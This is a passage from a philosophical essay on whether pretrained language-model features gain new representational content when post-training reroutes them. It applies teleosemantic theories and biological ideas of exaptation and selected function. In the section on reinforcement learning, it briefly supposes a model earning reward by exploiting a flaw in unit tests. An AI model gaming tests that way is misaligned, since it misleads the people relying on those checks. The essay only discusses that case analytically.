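The second premise only describes the case. The third is true of the earlier selection, but post-training may itself be further selection, and it may keep the producer for a new reason. Whether it does depends partly on the method. Chen and colleagues froze every layer except the last, so their training could not alter any producer and therefore could not select one, and the argument holds in that case. If the weights in earlier layers could have changed but did not, the new reward may have helped keep them the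 same. We can assume for now that this counts as selection.

A new reason for keeping a producer doesn't necessarily give the feature a new content. Suppose post-training had rewarded the model for predicting which companies would cut jobs the following year, and the bracket feature had helped. Next year's job cuts don't cause this year's brackets, so the producer can't have been selected for responding to the cuts, just as the frog's visual system can't have been selected for responding to nutrition.

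Losses are a harder case for the argument, because a loss leads the accountant to write brackets, which activate the feature. Responding to brackets was a means of responding to losses in post-training but not in pretraining, where a closing bracket follows an opening one whatever the brackets contain. If post-training selected the producer, then by Neander's second condition the feature's content changes from brackets to losses, even though its triggers stay the same.

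The feature's content could also narrow. If pretraining kept the feature because it responded to bracketed numbers in both tables and legal citations, and post-training kept it only because it responded to those in tables, its activity on citations might go from correct to mistaken. So the argument is safe if the producer was frozen during post-training. Otherwise, its defender needs a reason to give selection in pretraining more weight than selection in post-training.

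The causal condition also makes the theory hard to apply to features that help predict text. In pretraining, the words that come next can't cause the activations that predict them. Ruth Millikan, whose own theory starts from the consumer, raises a similar problem about thoughts, since no tomorrow has ever caused a thought about tomorrow. Neander can answer that her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*, covers only nonconceptual sensory-perceptual representations. But then her theory may not cover a feature for "this list is about to end". A feature for brackets already in the text is a better candidate for the theory.

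### Content from the consumer

*Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) illustrates the opposite approach with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. The monkeys run into trees when they hear the leopard call, look up at the eagle call, and look down at the snake call. On a consumer-based theory, the eagle call means "eagle" because looking up is the right thing to do when there is an eagle. It would still mean "eagle" even if the callers regularly produced it in response to clouds and low-flying aircraft.

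In Papineau's general scheme, a consumer whose purpose is to achieve some end E responds to a state R with behaviour B. R then represents C, the condition that ensures that B brings about E. Before post-training, the bracket feature's consumer raises the probability of a closing bracket (B) to predict the text accurately (E), which works if a bracket is open (C). After post-training, the new consumer subtracts the number (B) to reach the correct total (E), which works if the amount is a loss (C). This derivation does not depend on what triggers the feature. If the new consumer has replaced the old one, the feature has a new content.

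The two kinds of theory disagree about particular inputs. Setting aside the possibility that later selection changed the producer's function, they give these verdicts on the post-trained model:

| Input | Feature | Producer-based verdict | Consumer-based verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss in brackets, (450) | Active | Correct | Correct |
| A note reference, (3) | Active | Correct | False alarm |
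| A loss with a minus sign, −450 | Inactive | Correct | Missed loss |

A new use does not always change the success condition. Suppose pretraining kept a feature for French text because it helped predict French words, and post-training uses the same feature to make the model answer in French. Both responses succeed if the text is in French, so the feature keeps its content on a consumer-based theory too.

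Consumer-based content also doesn't have to match what usually triggers the feature. Papineau points out that a monkey loses very little by glancing at the sky needlessly but may die if it misses an eagle. The call can therefore have the function of warning about eagles even if most calls are false alarms. Similarly, suppose a feature makes a model check its work, each check reduces reward by 0.02, and correcting a mistake adds 1. The feature then raises reward on average when more than 2% of its activations accompany a mistake. On this theory it could mean "there is a mistake" and be wrong most of the time. A probe might then show only a weak correlation between the feature and the condition it represents.

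Without limits on the success condition, the feature would represent something absurdly specific, because subtracting the number gives the right total only if the table has no misprints and the model makes no other errors. Philosophers have raised the same objection about frogs, which benefit from a fly only if it is not infected and no crow is standing nearby. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Millikan replies that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer is sensitive to signs that carry the corresponding information. Brackets carry information about losses but not about misprints elsewhere in the table. Her reply makes content depend partly on the producer.

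Millikan also requires the producer and the consumer to be designed to cooperate, either by natural selection or by learning. Rerouting with a frozen producer might not meet this requirement, because the new consumer has adapted to the producer but not vice versa. Similarly, a leopard that learns to find monkeys by listening for their calls benefits from the calls, but the monkeys' calling was not selected to benefit the leopard. If post-training also keeps the producer because of the new use, the two do cooperate. So Millikan's version of the consumer-based argument may need later training to keep the producer for a new reason, the same possibility that creates trouble for the producer-based argument. Papineau's requirement is weaker, because he derives the producer's function from what its consumer needs.

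The two approaches disagree about Paul Pietroski's imaginary creatures, the kimu. The kimu were colour-blind until a mutation gave some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. Those with the mutation enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", while on Neander's it means "red". Pietroski finds the first reading implausible, because these kimu would eagerly join the snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

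The note reference (3) plays the same role for the model as the red flag does for the kimu. The model will subtract 3 even though the brackets don't mark a loss, so its behaviour follows the brackets. The philosopher Carolyn Price defends Millikan's reading of the kimu because avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red. Neander replies that content in cognitive science should help to explain how a system processes information, and theories of vision assume that it represents surface features before anything deeper. Both kinds of explanation are useful for a model. A researcher needs to know about brackets to predict when the feature will be active, and needs to know that brackets usually mark losses to explain why training connected the feature to subtraction. On this point the two theories may be explaining different things more than they are competing to explain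 the same thing.

### Old consumers alongside a new one

It is less clear what a consumer-based theory implies if the old consumer stays in place. If baboons learned to run towards the monkeys' eagle call because fleeing monkeys drop fruit, the monkeys' response would succeed when there is an eagle and the baboons' when there is fruit on the ground. One could say that the call has a different content for each audience, or look for a single content that explains the success of both. But "eagle and fruit" would make the call false on many occasions when it saves a monkey's life, and "eagle or fruit" would make it true when there is fruit and no eagle.

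It therefore seems best to give the feature a separate content for each consumer. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, allows one representation to have two contents at once. The bracket feature would mean "a bracket is open" for the weights that predict punctuation and "this is a loss" for the weights that do arithmetic. Its activity on (3) would be correct for one and mistaken for the other. Calling the feature "repurposed" would then overstate the change, since it has gained a content without losing its old one.

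This is probably the usual situation in a transformer, because many later components can read the same direction and post-training would rarely disconnect all of them. But if every later neuron that reads a feature counts as a separate consumer, the feature may have hundreds of slightly different contents. Papineau's notion of a specific function helps somewhat with this problem. A component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have when we divide the whole system into parts. The heart's is to pump blood, even though this also helps to deliver oxygen. Papineau applies the idea to vision, where an edge detector represents edges because the mechanism that receives its output builds representations of objects from them. In a language model, the relevant consumers would be groups of weights with a recognisable function, such as the circuits that Prakash and colleagues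 traced, rather than individual neurons. Researchers would have to find those groups before they could say how many contents a feature has.

### Recruitment by learning

Rerouting is more central to Fred Dretske's theory. He holds that a state's content is what it has the function of indicating, which can differ from what it actually indicates. In his 1988 version, learning makes an internal state a cause of behaviour because the state already indicates some condition, and indicating that condition thereby becomes the state's function. The state carries information before this learning, but it can be wrong only once it has that function.

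On this view, a feature acquires its function by being rerouted. If pretraining counts as learning, it already recruited the bracket feature because the feature indicated an open bracket. Post-training recruits the feature again, this time because it indicates a loss. The same inputs still trigger it, but different information now explains its effects, so its content changes.

This verdict agrees with the consumer-based one, but it depends on a stricter assumption. In Dretske's sense, the feature indicates a loss only if, under suitable background conditions, a loss is certain whenever the feature is active. That may hold in company accounts that all follow the convention, but not across the web, where bracketed numbers are often years or note references. Millikan's theory requires only that the feature coincide with losses often enough for the consumer to benefit.

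Under the certainty condition, an unchanged producer can carry new information when the training texts change. Suppose that 10% of bracketed numbers are losses in the pretraining text and all of them are losses in the post-training text. Only in the post-training text does a feature triggered by bracketed numbers carry the information that a number is a loss. Goldstein and Levinstein summarise Dretske's view as requiring a state to carry the relevant information at the end of its learning period. For a language model, this makes the mixture of training texts relevant to a feature's content even when its triggers stay the same.

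The theory also leaves unclear which link in a causal chain a state represents. Dretske's example is an ocean bacterium that contains tiny magnets. The magnets align with the earth's field and so guide the bacterium down to sediment with little oxygen, where it thrives. Their function might be to indicate oxygen-free sediment or only to indicate magnetic north. If someone uses a bar magnet to lead the bacterium upwards to its death, the magnets misrepresent on the first description but not on the second. Similarly, post-training may have recruited the bracket feature to indicate losses, but the feature does so by indicating brackets, so its function might still be only to indicate brackets.

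In 1986, Dretske proposed that a system represents the more distant condition only if it can learn any number of new ways of detecting it. A model that could learn to activate the same feature in response to minus signs, red print and the word "deficit" might meet this requirement. Learning each new way would involve retuning the feature, however, so a feature that has only been rerouted would give little evidence that the model can do this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers also dispute whether such an ability would solve the problem.

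Millikan's objection, as Metapsychology's review of *Varieties of Meaning* explains, is different. She denies that a producer's purpose is to make signs that carry information, though it does make such signs when it does its job in the normal way. Gradient descent seems to support her. The training signal that reaches a feature is proportional to its readout, so a feature that nothing reads gets no signal, however much information it carries. Training therefore never favours a feature just for indicating something. Dretske could accept this, because his theory also requires the information to explain an effect on behaviour.

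### Task functions and exploited relations

Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, varitel semantics, combines the information a state carries with the job it helps to do. A system's task functions are outcomes that it produces robustly and that some process has stabilised. An outcome is robust if it occurs in response to a range of inputs and under a range of conditions. For example, a plant's flower closing isn't robust if only temperature changes trigger it, but it is minimally robust if light changes trigger it too. Natural selection, learning and the outcome's own contribution to the system's survival can each stabilise an outcome. An internal state represents a condition if it carries correlational information about the condition and this information directly helps explain how the system performs its task function.

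In pretraining, the relevant outcome is predicting closing brackets accurately, and the feature's correlation with opening brackets explains this directly. In post-training, the outcome is a correct total. The correlation with losses explains this directly, while the correlation with brackets matters only because brackets mark losses. On Shea's theory, the feature therefore comes to represent losses, provided the model totals many kinds of table correctly and hasn't just memorised the answer to one. The theory doesn't require certainty, as Dretske's does, and it makes the correlation with losses part of what gives the feature its content, which Papineau's scheme does not.

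Shea holds that a system can exploit structural correspondences as well as correlations. In a structural correspondence, relations among internal states mirror relations among things in the world. The philosopher Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, discusses a language model in which events mentioned in prompts lie in roughly chronological order along certain directions. He argues that this order alone does not make the directions represent time, because such correspondences are everywhere. The model must also exploit the order in a way that explains its success at some task.

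Suppose that a base model has a direction along which the order of its activations mirrors the order of events, but it makes no use of that order. Post-training then teaches it to sort events by comparing their positions along the direction. On this account, rerouting would turn a mere correspondence into a representation, because the model now uses the order, even though the order itself hasn't changed. But as Williams points out, the activations might mirror the order of events only because they mirror some pattern in how people write about them. If that pattern better explains the model's success, the direction represents the pattern rather than the order of events.

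The same doubt applies to the bracket feature. For a model that has processed only text, a "loss" might be just a negative figure, whether or not any company lost money. *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024) reports an argument by Mollo and Millière that language models can acquire functions that involve the world beyond text. On their account, these functions would set a standard of correctness for the models' internal states. Williams considers it a live empirical possibility that text-only models represent things in the world. The comparison between brackets and losses does not depend on the answer, because the sign of a figure already differs from the punctuation around it.

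### Description and command

Whether a feature has "the same content" may be two questions. Millikan borrows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can be used to choose what to buy or to record what somebody has bought. If the list doesn't match what is in the bag, the error is in the bag when the list was meant for shopping, but in the list when it was meant as a record. Millikan calls a representation directive if its function is to guide its users to bring about what it represents, and descriptive if its users' response is supposed to succeed only when what it represents is already the case.

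Ruth Millikan argues that some simple representations both describe and direct, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations. When a hen finds food, her call to her chicks describes ("here's food now") and directs ("come here now and eat!"). The two contents differ, and the chicks don't need to combine a belief about food with a desire to eat, because the call leads straight to action.

This allows a feature's directive content to change while its descriptive content stays the same. For example, the French feature's consumers succeed if the text is in French, both before and after post-training. In the base model, the feature might direct later layers to make French words more probable in the continuation, while in the post-trained model it directs them to answer in French. On a consumer-based theory, both of the bracket feature's contents are new. Its descriptive content has changed from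 "a bracket is open" to "this is a loss", and its directive content from "close it" to "subtract". On a producer-based account of its descriptive content, only the directive content has changed.

The distinction suggests an interpretation of the self-correction experiment, in which a direction from the base model made only the reasoning model backtrack. The direction might represent the same condition in both models, perhaps that the current line of work has run into difficulty. In the reasoning model, it might also represent an instruction to change approach. This would fit Ward and colleagues' conjecture about one abstract concept with two uses.

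Their measurements don't establish that interpretation. Nobody has shown that the direction responds to difficulty in either model, or what the base model does with it. If the base model used the direction to predict that an author would express doubt, its success condition was probably that the author was in doubt. Backtracking to get the right answer succeeds if the current approach is failing. Authors can be confident in failing approaches or doubt sound ones, so on a consumer-based theory the descriptive content would then have changed too. However, it is less clear what counted as success for the post-trained model, because it learned to imitate another model's text and was not itself rewarded for correct answers.

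Some philosophers doubt that directive content distinguishes some representations from others. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the core claims of teleosemantics, together with the claim that simple representations are pushmi-pullyu (both descriptive and directive), entail that all representations are. If he is right, every feature with a consumer has some directive content, and giving it a new readout would almost automatically change that content. The only interesting question would then be whether its descriptive content had changed too.

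There is also a risk of mistaking any cause of a behaviour for a command to produce it. In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, the philosopher Zina Ward (2026) asks what makes a state that shapes a system's behaviour a representation at all. Adding a direction can make a model refuse, switch languages or write "Wait", but a blow to a radio can also make it change stations without representing a station. On Millikan's account, a directive representation must have the function of bringing about what it represents. Steering experiments alone can't show that a direction has this function, because adding it may produce an effect that training never favoured.

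### Turning the verdicts into experiments

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, offers a way to test such claims. She divides a network at some layer into an upstream system, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and a downstream system, which turns h(s) into an output. The activations at that layer represent a property Z if they meet three criteria:

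- **Information:** they carry information about Z.
- **Use:** the system uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent Z on some input.

She intends these as building blocks that both producer-based and consumer-based theorists can adopt, rather than as a complete definition.

A successful probe shows that the activations meet the information criterion. To test for use, the experimenter edits the activation so that it no longer carries as much information about Z. If g is a probe for Z, a is the edit and H is the entropy of the probe's prediction, the edit must satisfy

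H(g(a(h(s)))) > H(g(h(s)))

The edit must make every suitable probe for Z less certain without changing the predictions of probes for other properties. A probe is suitable if it is successful and could plausibly stand in for how the downstream system reads the activation. For example, if the downstream system is linear, the probes should be too. If the edit makes the output worse, the system was using the information about Z. To test for misrepresentation, the experimenter edits the activation to move the probes' predictions closer to the truth about Z. If the output improves, the original activation had misrepresented Z.

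We could give both versions of the imaginary model a table with a profit of 500 and a note reference, (3). Suppose the post-trained model treats the 3 as a loss and gives a total of 497. If switching off the bracket feature at the 3 changes the answer to 500, the feature misrepresented the number as a loss. If switching off the feature at the same place in the base model makes it worse at predicting the closing bracket, the feature correctly represented an open bracket. The same activation on the same text would then be a mistake in one model and correct in the other, as a consumer-based theory predicts.

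In this experiment, switching off the feature removes information about both brackets and losses, but Harding's tests require the edit to leave other properties alone. The edit would meet this requirement only if other activations at the same layer also carried information about the open bracket, so that a probe for brackets still worked. Harding expects researchers to relax the requirement in practice. But when a single direction carries information about two closely correlated properties, they may have to rely on inputs such as (3), in which one property occurs without the other.

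A supporter of Neander could accept both experimental results but say that the feature correctly registered a bracket in both models, and that the later weights in the post-trained model wrongly treated the bracket as a sign of a loss. Harding's tests can't rule this out, because they evaluate activations by their effect on a task the experimenter chose. She acknowledges that it is harder to say which task gives a component its function when pretraining and later tuning have different objectives.

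Yetman would drop the misrepresentation criterion. Harding includes it because misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. Yetman replies that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. But the two theories differ over cases of error, so without the criterion the experiments would show only that a rerouted feature carries the same information and has a new use, which both sides already accept.

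For self-correction, these tests would require more than adding the direction. Researchers would first have to show that the direction carries information about a definite condition, such as whether the current approach will reach the right answer. They could then reduce this information at points where the reasoning model normally abandons a failing approach, and see whether it solves fewer problems. They could also weaken the direction at points where it is strong but the approach is sound. If the model then stopped making needless changes of approach and solved more problems, those activations were false alarms. Finally, they could weaken the direction in the base model on the same passages and measure how well it predicts the text. If its predictions got worse there, activations that were false alarms in the reasoning model were useful in the base model. A consumer-based theorist would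 expect this result if the new use had changed their content.

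## Exaptation and the selection that maintains a feature

When post-training puts a pretrained feature to a new use, it may also begin to maintain the feature because of that use. Whether the feature's content changes depends partly on whether this happens. Similarly, evolution often puts old organs to new uses, and biologists disagree about when a new use becomes an organ's function.

### Adaptation, exaptation and effect

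In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) tried to separate what a trait does for an organism now from why the trait exists. They defined an adaptation as a trait that natural selection built for its present role. An exaptation is useful in its present role but arose as an adaptation for something else, or as a by-product that did nothing for the organism.

Gould and Vrba's main example is a common scenario for the evolution of birds, which they use without claiming it is correct. In this scenario, feathers first evolved for insulation. Later, the ancestors of birds caught insects with their feathered arms, and selection favoured large feathers arranged along the arm because they made it a better trap. These large feathers later helped with flight. The basic design of feathers is therefore an adaptation for insulation and an exaptation for flight. Once flight mattered to survival, selection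 modified feathers to improve it. Gould and Vrba call such later modifications secondary adaptations.

Another of their examples closely resembles rerouting. The black heron of Africa fishes by spreading its wings forward over shallow water, and the shade helps it see its prey. Its wings seem no different from those of related species that don't fish this way, but its nervous system produces a new posture. Gould and Vrba classify the nervous control as an adaptation for fishing and the wing as an exaptation. If the wing stands for a pretrained feature and the nervous control for a new readout, this is pure rerouting. Retuning the feature to suit its new readout would then be a secondary adaptation.

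Gould and Vrba followed the biologist George Williams in reserving "function" for the operation of an adaptation. They called the useful operation of an exaptation an effect, so in their terms shading the water is an effect of the heron's wing, not a function. A trait's function, in this sense, helps explain how the trait came to exist. Shading can't explain how herons came to have wings, because their ancestors had wings before they used them for shade.

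Gould and Vrba worried that biologists routinely infer a trait's origin from its present use. Female spotted hyenas, for example, have genitals that look like a male's, and clan members inspect each other's genitals when they greet. One hyena researcher concluded that the females' organs evolved for greeting. Gould and Vrba suggested that the organs might instead be a by-product of the hormones that make female hyenas large and dominant, and that hyenas only later began to use them in greetings.

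Future usefulness can't explain a trait's existence either. Some biologists had argued that genomes contain so much repeated DNA because spare copies leave evolution free to experiment. Gould and Vrba replied that a later benefit can't cause the copies to exist now. Similarly, pretraining can't have kept a feature because it would later be useful for reinforcement learning. But material with no present use can still become useful later. In the modular-arithmetic networks of Sager and colleagues, neurons that contributed almost nothing to addition made subtraction easier to learn. Gould and Vrba call traits with no current benefit nonaptations and regard them as a major source of exaptations.

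The word "exaptation" never became common in biology. In *Exapting Exaptation*, Larson, Stephens and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of a clear distinction between exaptation and adaptation. Several selective pressures usually act on a trait at once, and their relative importance shifts gradually, so the trait may not change roles at any particular moment. Most adaptations also developed from something that once had a different use, so they would count as exaptations too. Larson and colleagues propose keeping the term for deliberate reassignment, as when Trinidadian musicians made drums out of oil containers. Post-training would rarely qualify under that definition, because developers deliberately change what a model does but seldom know which features the change will use.

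Even if we accept Gould and Vrba's terms, a trait's origin doesn't settle its current function. Suppose herons whose wings cast poor shade have been starving for thousands of generations. Shading then helps explain why herons still have wings of this shape, but not how they first got them.

### When a new use becomes a function

Historical theories of function disagree about which past selection determines a trait's function. If only the first selection counts, the function of feathers is insulation, not flight. If all past selection counts, feathers have both functions, but a penguin's flippers still have the function of flight, because selection once favoured its ancestors' forelimbs for flying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the penguin to show why a historical theory has to allow traits to lose functions.

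Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, and Peter Godfrey-Smith (1994) therefore count only recent selection toward a trait's function. This includes maintenance selection, which keeps a trait unchanged by eliminating harmful mutations as they arise. On this account, feathers have the function of flight if birds with feathers less suited to flight have recently left fewer offspring for that reason. A trait can gain a new function without becoming more common. In Griffiths's example, baring the teeth evolved in some primates as preparation for attack and later came to express anger. There is no reason to assume that more animals bared their teeth as a result.

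Griffiths counts selection as recent if it occurred within the time a useless trait would take to degenerate noticeably, given the mutation rate and population size. If a trait has not contributed to fitness by doing F during that time, it is a vestige relative to F. Because mutations might happen to be unusually rare in that period, Griffiths also counts selection that would have acted if they had occurred at the expected rate.

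We can estimate a similar period for a network trained with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, a weight that receives no other signal retains this fraction of its size after n steps:

(1 − ηλ)ⁿ ≈ exp(−ηλn)

With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and weight decay of λ = 0.1, an unused weight loses about 95% of its size in 100,000 steps. With η = 0.000001 and the same λ, it loses less than 0.1% in 8,000 steps. By Griffiths's standard, the second run is too short for decay to turn a feature that has become useless into a vestige, so a feature's survival through such a run is not evidence that it was useful.

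Schwartz (1999), in *Proper Function and Recent Selection*, objects that a plainly useful trait may not have been under recent selection for its usefulness. Selection requires heritable differences that affect fitness, and a population may have none. Or selection may maintain the trait because of some other effect. For example, a mutation might make feathers worse both for flight and for keeping chicks warm, so that the affected chicks die of cold before they fly. If all inferior feathers disappeared in this way, flight would not be a function of feathers on the recent-selection account, even though birds use them to fly. Schwartz adds that biologists rarely have the evidence to rule such cases out.

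On his alternative, the continuing usefulness account, a trait has the function F if selection at some time built, modified or maintained it because it did F, and if doing F has recently made an important contribution to survival and reproduction. The selection can be ancient, and the recent contribution need not involve any selection.

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, extends the historical approach to changes within one lifetime. On his theory, a trait can get a function because some activity helped it outlast its rivals, even if it was never copied. Garson and Papineau (2019), in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*, illustrate this with a rat in a new environment where red things are edible and blue things are not. One synapse is active when the rat sees red and another when it sees blue, and both connect to a neuron that triggers eating.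 Because eating red things brings a reward, the rat's brain keeps the first synapse and eliminates the second. The surviving synapse now has the function of triggering eating.

Garson and Papineau argue that learning can produce new contents in the same way. On a consumer-based theory, the synapse's activity represents something edible, and on Neander's producer-based theory, it represents something red. Neither content has to match anything the rat's ancestors encountered.

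These accounts differ in how they treat a vestigial organ and an organ with two uses. The human appendix once housed bacteria that digested cellulose, and in *Sex and Death*, Sterelny and Griffiths (1999) call it an adaptation that no longer improves our fitness. Bone both stores phosphate and supports the body. According to one hypothesis that Gould and Vrba discuss, early vertebrates deposited calcium phosphate in their skin as a store of phosphate, and bone came to support the body only much later.

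| Selection that counts | Appendix: digesting cellulose | Bone: storing phosphate | Bone: supporting the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| First selection only | Function | Function | Effect only |
| Recent selection | No function | Function if recent selection preserved bone for storage | Function if recent selection preserved bone for support |
| Any past selection, plus recent usefulness | No function | Function | Function |
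| Any past reproduction or retention | Function | Function | Function |

The last row follows Garson and Papineau's short definition, which has no time limit and would need one to exclude the appendix. The same problem can arise within a lifetime. If the rat moves somewhere without red food, its synapse may survive for a while simply because no other synapse competes with it.

Schwartz's account works well for both organs, but it is harder to apply to a rerouted feature. In the earlier imaginary example, post-training connected the bracket feature to subtraction. The feature now contributes to correct totals, so it meets the second condition. It meets the first only if training selected it for that contribution, but in pure rerouting, training changed only the readout.

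Schwartz acknowledges that this kind of case can be ambiguous, because we can sometimes describe a change either as modifying an existing part or as adding a new part that leaves the old one alone. In the second description, the function belongs to the new part. He thinks biologists can usually tell where one organ ends and another begins. Whether a feature has gained a new function depends on whether we treat the feature and its readout as one part or two. If they are one part, training modified that part to help with subtraction. If they are two, the feature has the new function only if training also helped to maintain it.

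### Neuronal recycling

Learning can establish a new use within one brain, as it does with reading. Sterelny and Griffiths describe reading as highly useful today but not an adaptation. Writing is only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built a brain area for it. Yet literate adults have a patch of visual cortex that responds strongly to written words, in roughly the same place on the left side of the brain whichever script they read.

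In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007), Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed that learning to read takes over part of the cortex that already recognises objects, a process they called neuronal recycling. They argued that this region's existing properties make it suitable for reading. It tolerates changes in size and position, so a reader can recognise a word anywhere on a page and in large or small print. It is also sensitive to how lines meet, which helps to identify both objects and letters.

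These properties survive, but children must unlearn another one for letters. The visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same object, which helps when a cup's handle might point either way, but a reader has to tell "b" from "d". Dehaene and Cohen use this older tendency to explain why young children often write letters backwards. They also expected reading to take some cortical territory from older uses.

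Neuronal recycling involves both retuning and a new readout, unlike the heron's fishing, which is pure rerouting. The cortex is retuned to respond to strings of letters, and language areas begin to use its output. Post-training could well combine retuning and rerouting in a similar way.

The function of this patch of cortex depends on which kind of selection we consider. Evolution selected it for recognising objects, so reading is an effect of the patch rather than its evolved function. If learning is also a kind of selection, as Garson and Papineau argue, the patch acquires the function of recognising words during a person's lifetime. A pretrained feature can acquire a new function in the same way only if gradient descent is also a kind of selection.

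### Whether gradient descent selects

One reason to doubt that gradient descent is a form of selection is that it adjusts a single network, whereas natural selection sorts a population of variants. Training normally doesn't produce many versions of a model and discard the worst.

The philosopher Justine Kingsbury, whose objections Garson and Papineau discuss, argues that selection requires reproduction as well. She describes a beach on which the harder rocks erode more slowly. Their hardness explains why they are still there, but it isn't their function. Likewise, whatever explains why a feature lasts through training might not be its function.

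Garson and Papineau reply that the rocks do not form a population, because the rate at which one rock erodes has no effect on the others. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) defines a population as individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Synapses that compete for the same neuron meet this condition. Garson and Papineau also point out that neural selection can be cumulative. In zebrafish, the winner of one competition between nerve fibres can grow new branches and form more connections, which a surviving rock cannot do.

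Features in a network can compete in a similar way. Suppose a network predicts a target t from two features, with output y = u₁h₁ + u₂h₂ and loss ½(t − y)². Gradient descent changes the two readouts by

Δu₁ = η(t − y)h₁

Δu₂ = η(t − y)h₂

Both changes depend on the remaining error, t − y. If the first feature accounts for the whole target, the error is zero and the second feature gets no training signal. As long as that remains true, weight decay shrinks the second feature's readout. The relevant population would be the features inside one network, just as the rat's synapses are a population inside one brain. Training is also cumulative, since later layers build their features from those in earlier layers.

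But gradient descent differs from natural selection in how it produces changes. Evolution tries out mutations, most of them useless, while gradient descent computes a change that should help. Among all small changes δ to the weights, the standard update is the one that minimises

g · δ + |δ|² / 2η

where g is the gradient of the loss. The first term estimates how much a change would alter the loss, and the second penalises large changes. Setting the derivative to zero gives g + δ/η = 0, so δ = −ηg, which is the usual rule. One can therefore describe each step as a comparison of many neighbouring networks, only one of which ever exists.

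Griffiths accepts something similar for artefacts. A designer who considers several shapes for a tool and makes only the best has selected among hypothetical alternatives, and he thinks this is enough to give the shape a function. An artefact can even have a function it can't perform. Some old racing cars had tapered tails because their designers held a false theory about drag, and on Griffiths's view the tails still have the function of reducing drag. The gradient is also an estimate, accurate only for small changes, so an update can fail to have the effect that explains why training made it. But Griffiths's account relies on a designer's beliefs, and gradient descent has none. Extending the account to training means treating the computed estimate as a substitute for those beliefs.

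Nicholas Shea's theory avoids much of this dispute, because it allows feedback to stabilise an outcome without a population. Training provides such feedback whenever it makes successful outputs more likely to recur. Buller similarly prefers a weak version of the historical theory, which gives selection a smaller role than the strong version does. If a history of useful contributions is enough for a feature to have a function, the lack of competing networks matters less.

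Whether learning counts as selection still depends on the kind of feedback. In Hebbian learning, neurons that are active together become connected whether or not the connection is useful. Garson and Papineau deny that this is selection, and they use an account borrowed from Millikan to give the resulting connections functions. Gradient descent is more like the rat's reward learning, because each weight's update depends on how that weight affects the loss.

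Reinforcement learning is even closer to selection, because it samples actual variants. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a problem and training scores them relative to the group. Each correct answer scores about 1.73 if two are correct, but only about 0.58 if six are. How strongly training reinforces one answer depends on how the others did, so the answers interact in much the way Garson requires. But the competitors are answers, so a feature can get a function only by contributing to the better ones.

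On this view, a feature's function comes from the effect that training reinforced, whether or not developers intended it. Garson and Papineau make a similar point about addiction. Addictive drugs release dopamine directly, and the dopamine reinforces drug-seeking even though the drug provides no biological benefit. They conclude that this "rogue" selection mechanism gives drug-seeking the function of obtaining the drug. By the same reasoning, if a model earns rewards by exploiting a flaw in some unit tests, training could give the responsible features the function of exploiting that flaw.

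The case for counting gradient descent as selection seems stronger when training has built or strengthened a feature because of its effect. The effect then explains why the feature is there, as historical theories of function require. The case is much less clear when training has not changed the feature at all.

### Features that training leaves alone

In pure rerouting, the weights that produce a feature may stay exactly as they were. One possible reason is that the gradient of the later loss is zero for those weights. Near a weight's current value w₀, the loss is approximately

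L(w₀ + δ) ≈ L(w₀) + gδ + ½cδ²

where g is the slope and c the curvature. If the feature is useful as it is, g can be zero while c is positive. Any small change in the weight then increases the loss, and if noise or another update moves the weight by δ, a gradient of cδ pushes it back. This resembles maintenance selection, which eliminates harmful mutations. If the feature is irrelevant, g and c are both zero and nothing resists the change. As long as the weight stays put, the two cases look identical.

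In reinforcement learning, the gradient can be zero even for a weight that success depends on. If all eight answers to a problem are correct, no weight gets a signal from that problem, including weights without which all eight would have been wrong. This is Schwartz's case of a useful trait that doesn't vary. Griffiths might still say the feature has a function, provided that training would have acted on it if the answers had varied as much as expected.

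A weight can also stay the same because developers froze it, because two examples pushed it in opposite directions, or because rounding erased a tiny update. The large share of weights that reinforcement learning leaves unchanged is therefore weak evidence about whether training needed their existing values. When Mukherjee and colleagues froze those weights, training still worked, so changing them was unnecessary. But freezing a weight preserves its value, so the experiment can't show whether training needed that value.

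A more direct test is to remove the feature from the post-trained model and measure the later training objective. For a feature along the unit vector v, the experimenter replaces each activation vector a with

a′ = a − (v · a − m)v

where m is the feature's average strength on similar text. The feature then has the same strength on every input and so carries no information. The model writes new answers to prompts from the later training, and the experimenter scores them by the same standard as before. If J is the average objective, the feature's contribution is

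M = J(with the feature) − J(without it)

Almost any disturbance to the activations can do some harm, so the experimenter should compare M with the loss from removing random directions along which the activations vary by a similar amount. If M is clearly larger, the feature contributes to the later objective. If M is close to zero, the feature may be irrelevant, or a second feature may be able to do the same job. Removing both features at once would help distinguish these possibilities.

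M can be misleading if the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Removing a feature for French text would change the model's French and increase the penalty, even if the reward came only from mathematics. By this measure, later training would seem to maintain almost every working pretrained feature. Measuring the reward and the penalty separately avoids this problem. If removing a feature affects only the penalty, the feature helps the model reproduce its earlier outputs, which suggests that it still serves its original function.

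Removal also affects every use of a feature at once. Schwartz describes researchers who bred mice without a gene called Syk to study its role in developing immune cells. Most of the mice died before or just after birth, apparently because blood vessels need the gene too. The experiment showed that the gene was vital, but selection may maintain it for its role in blood vessels rather than in immunity.

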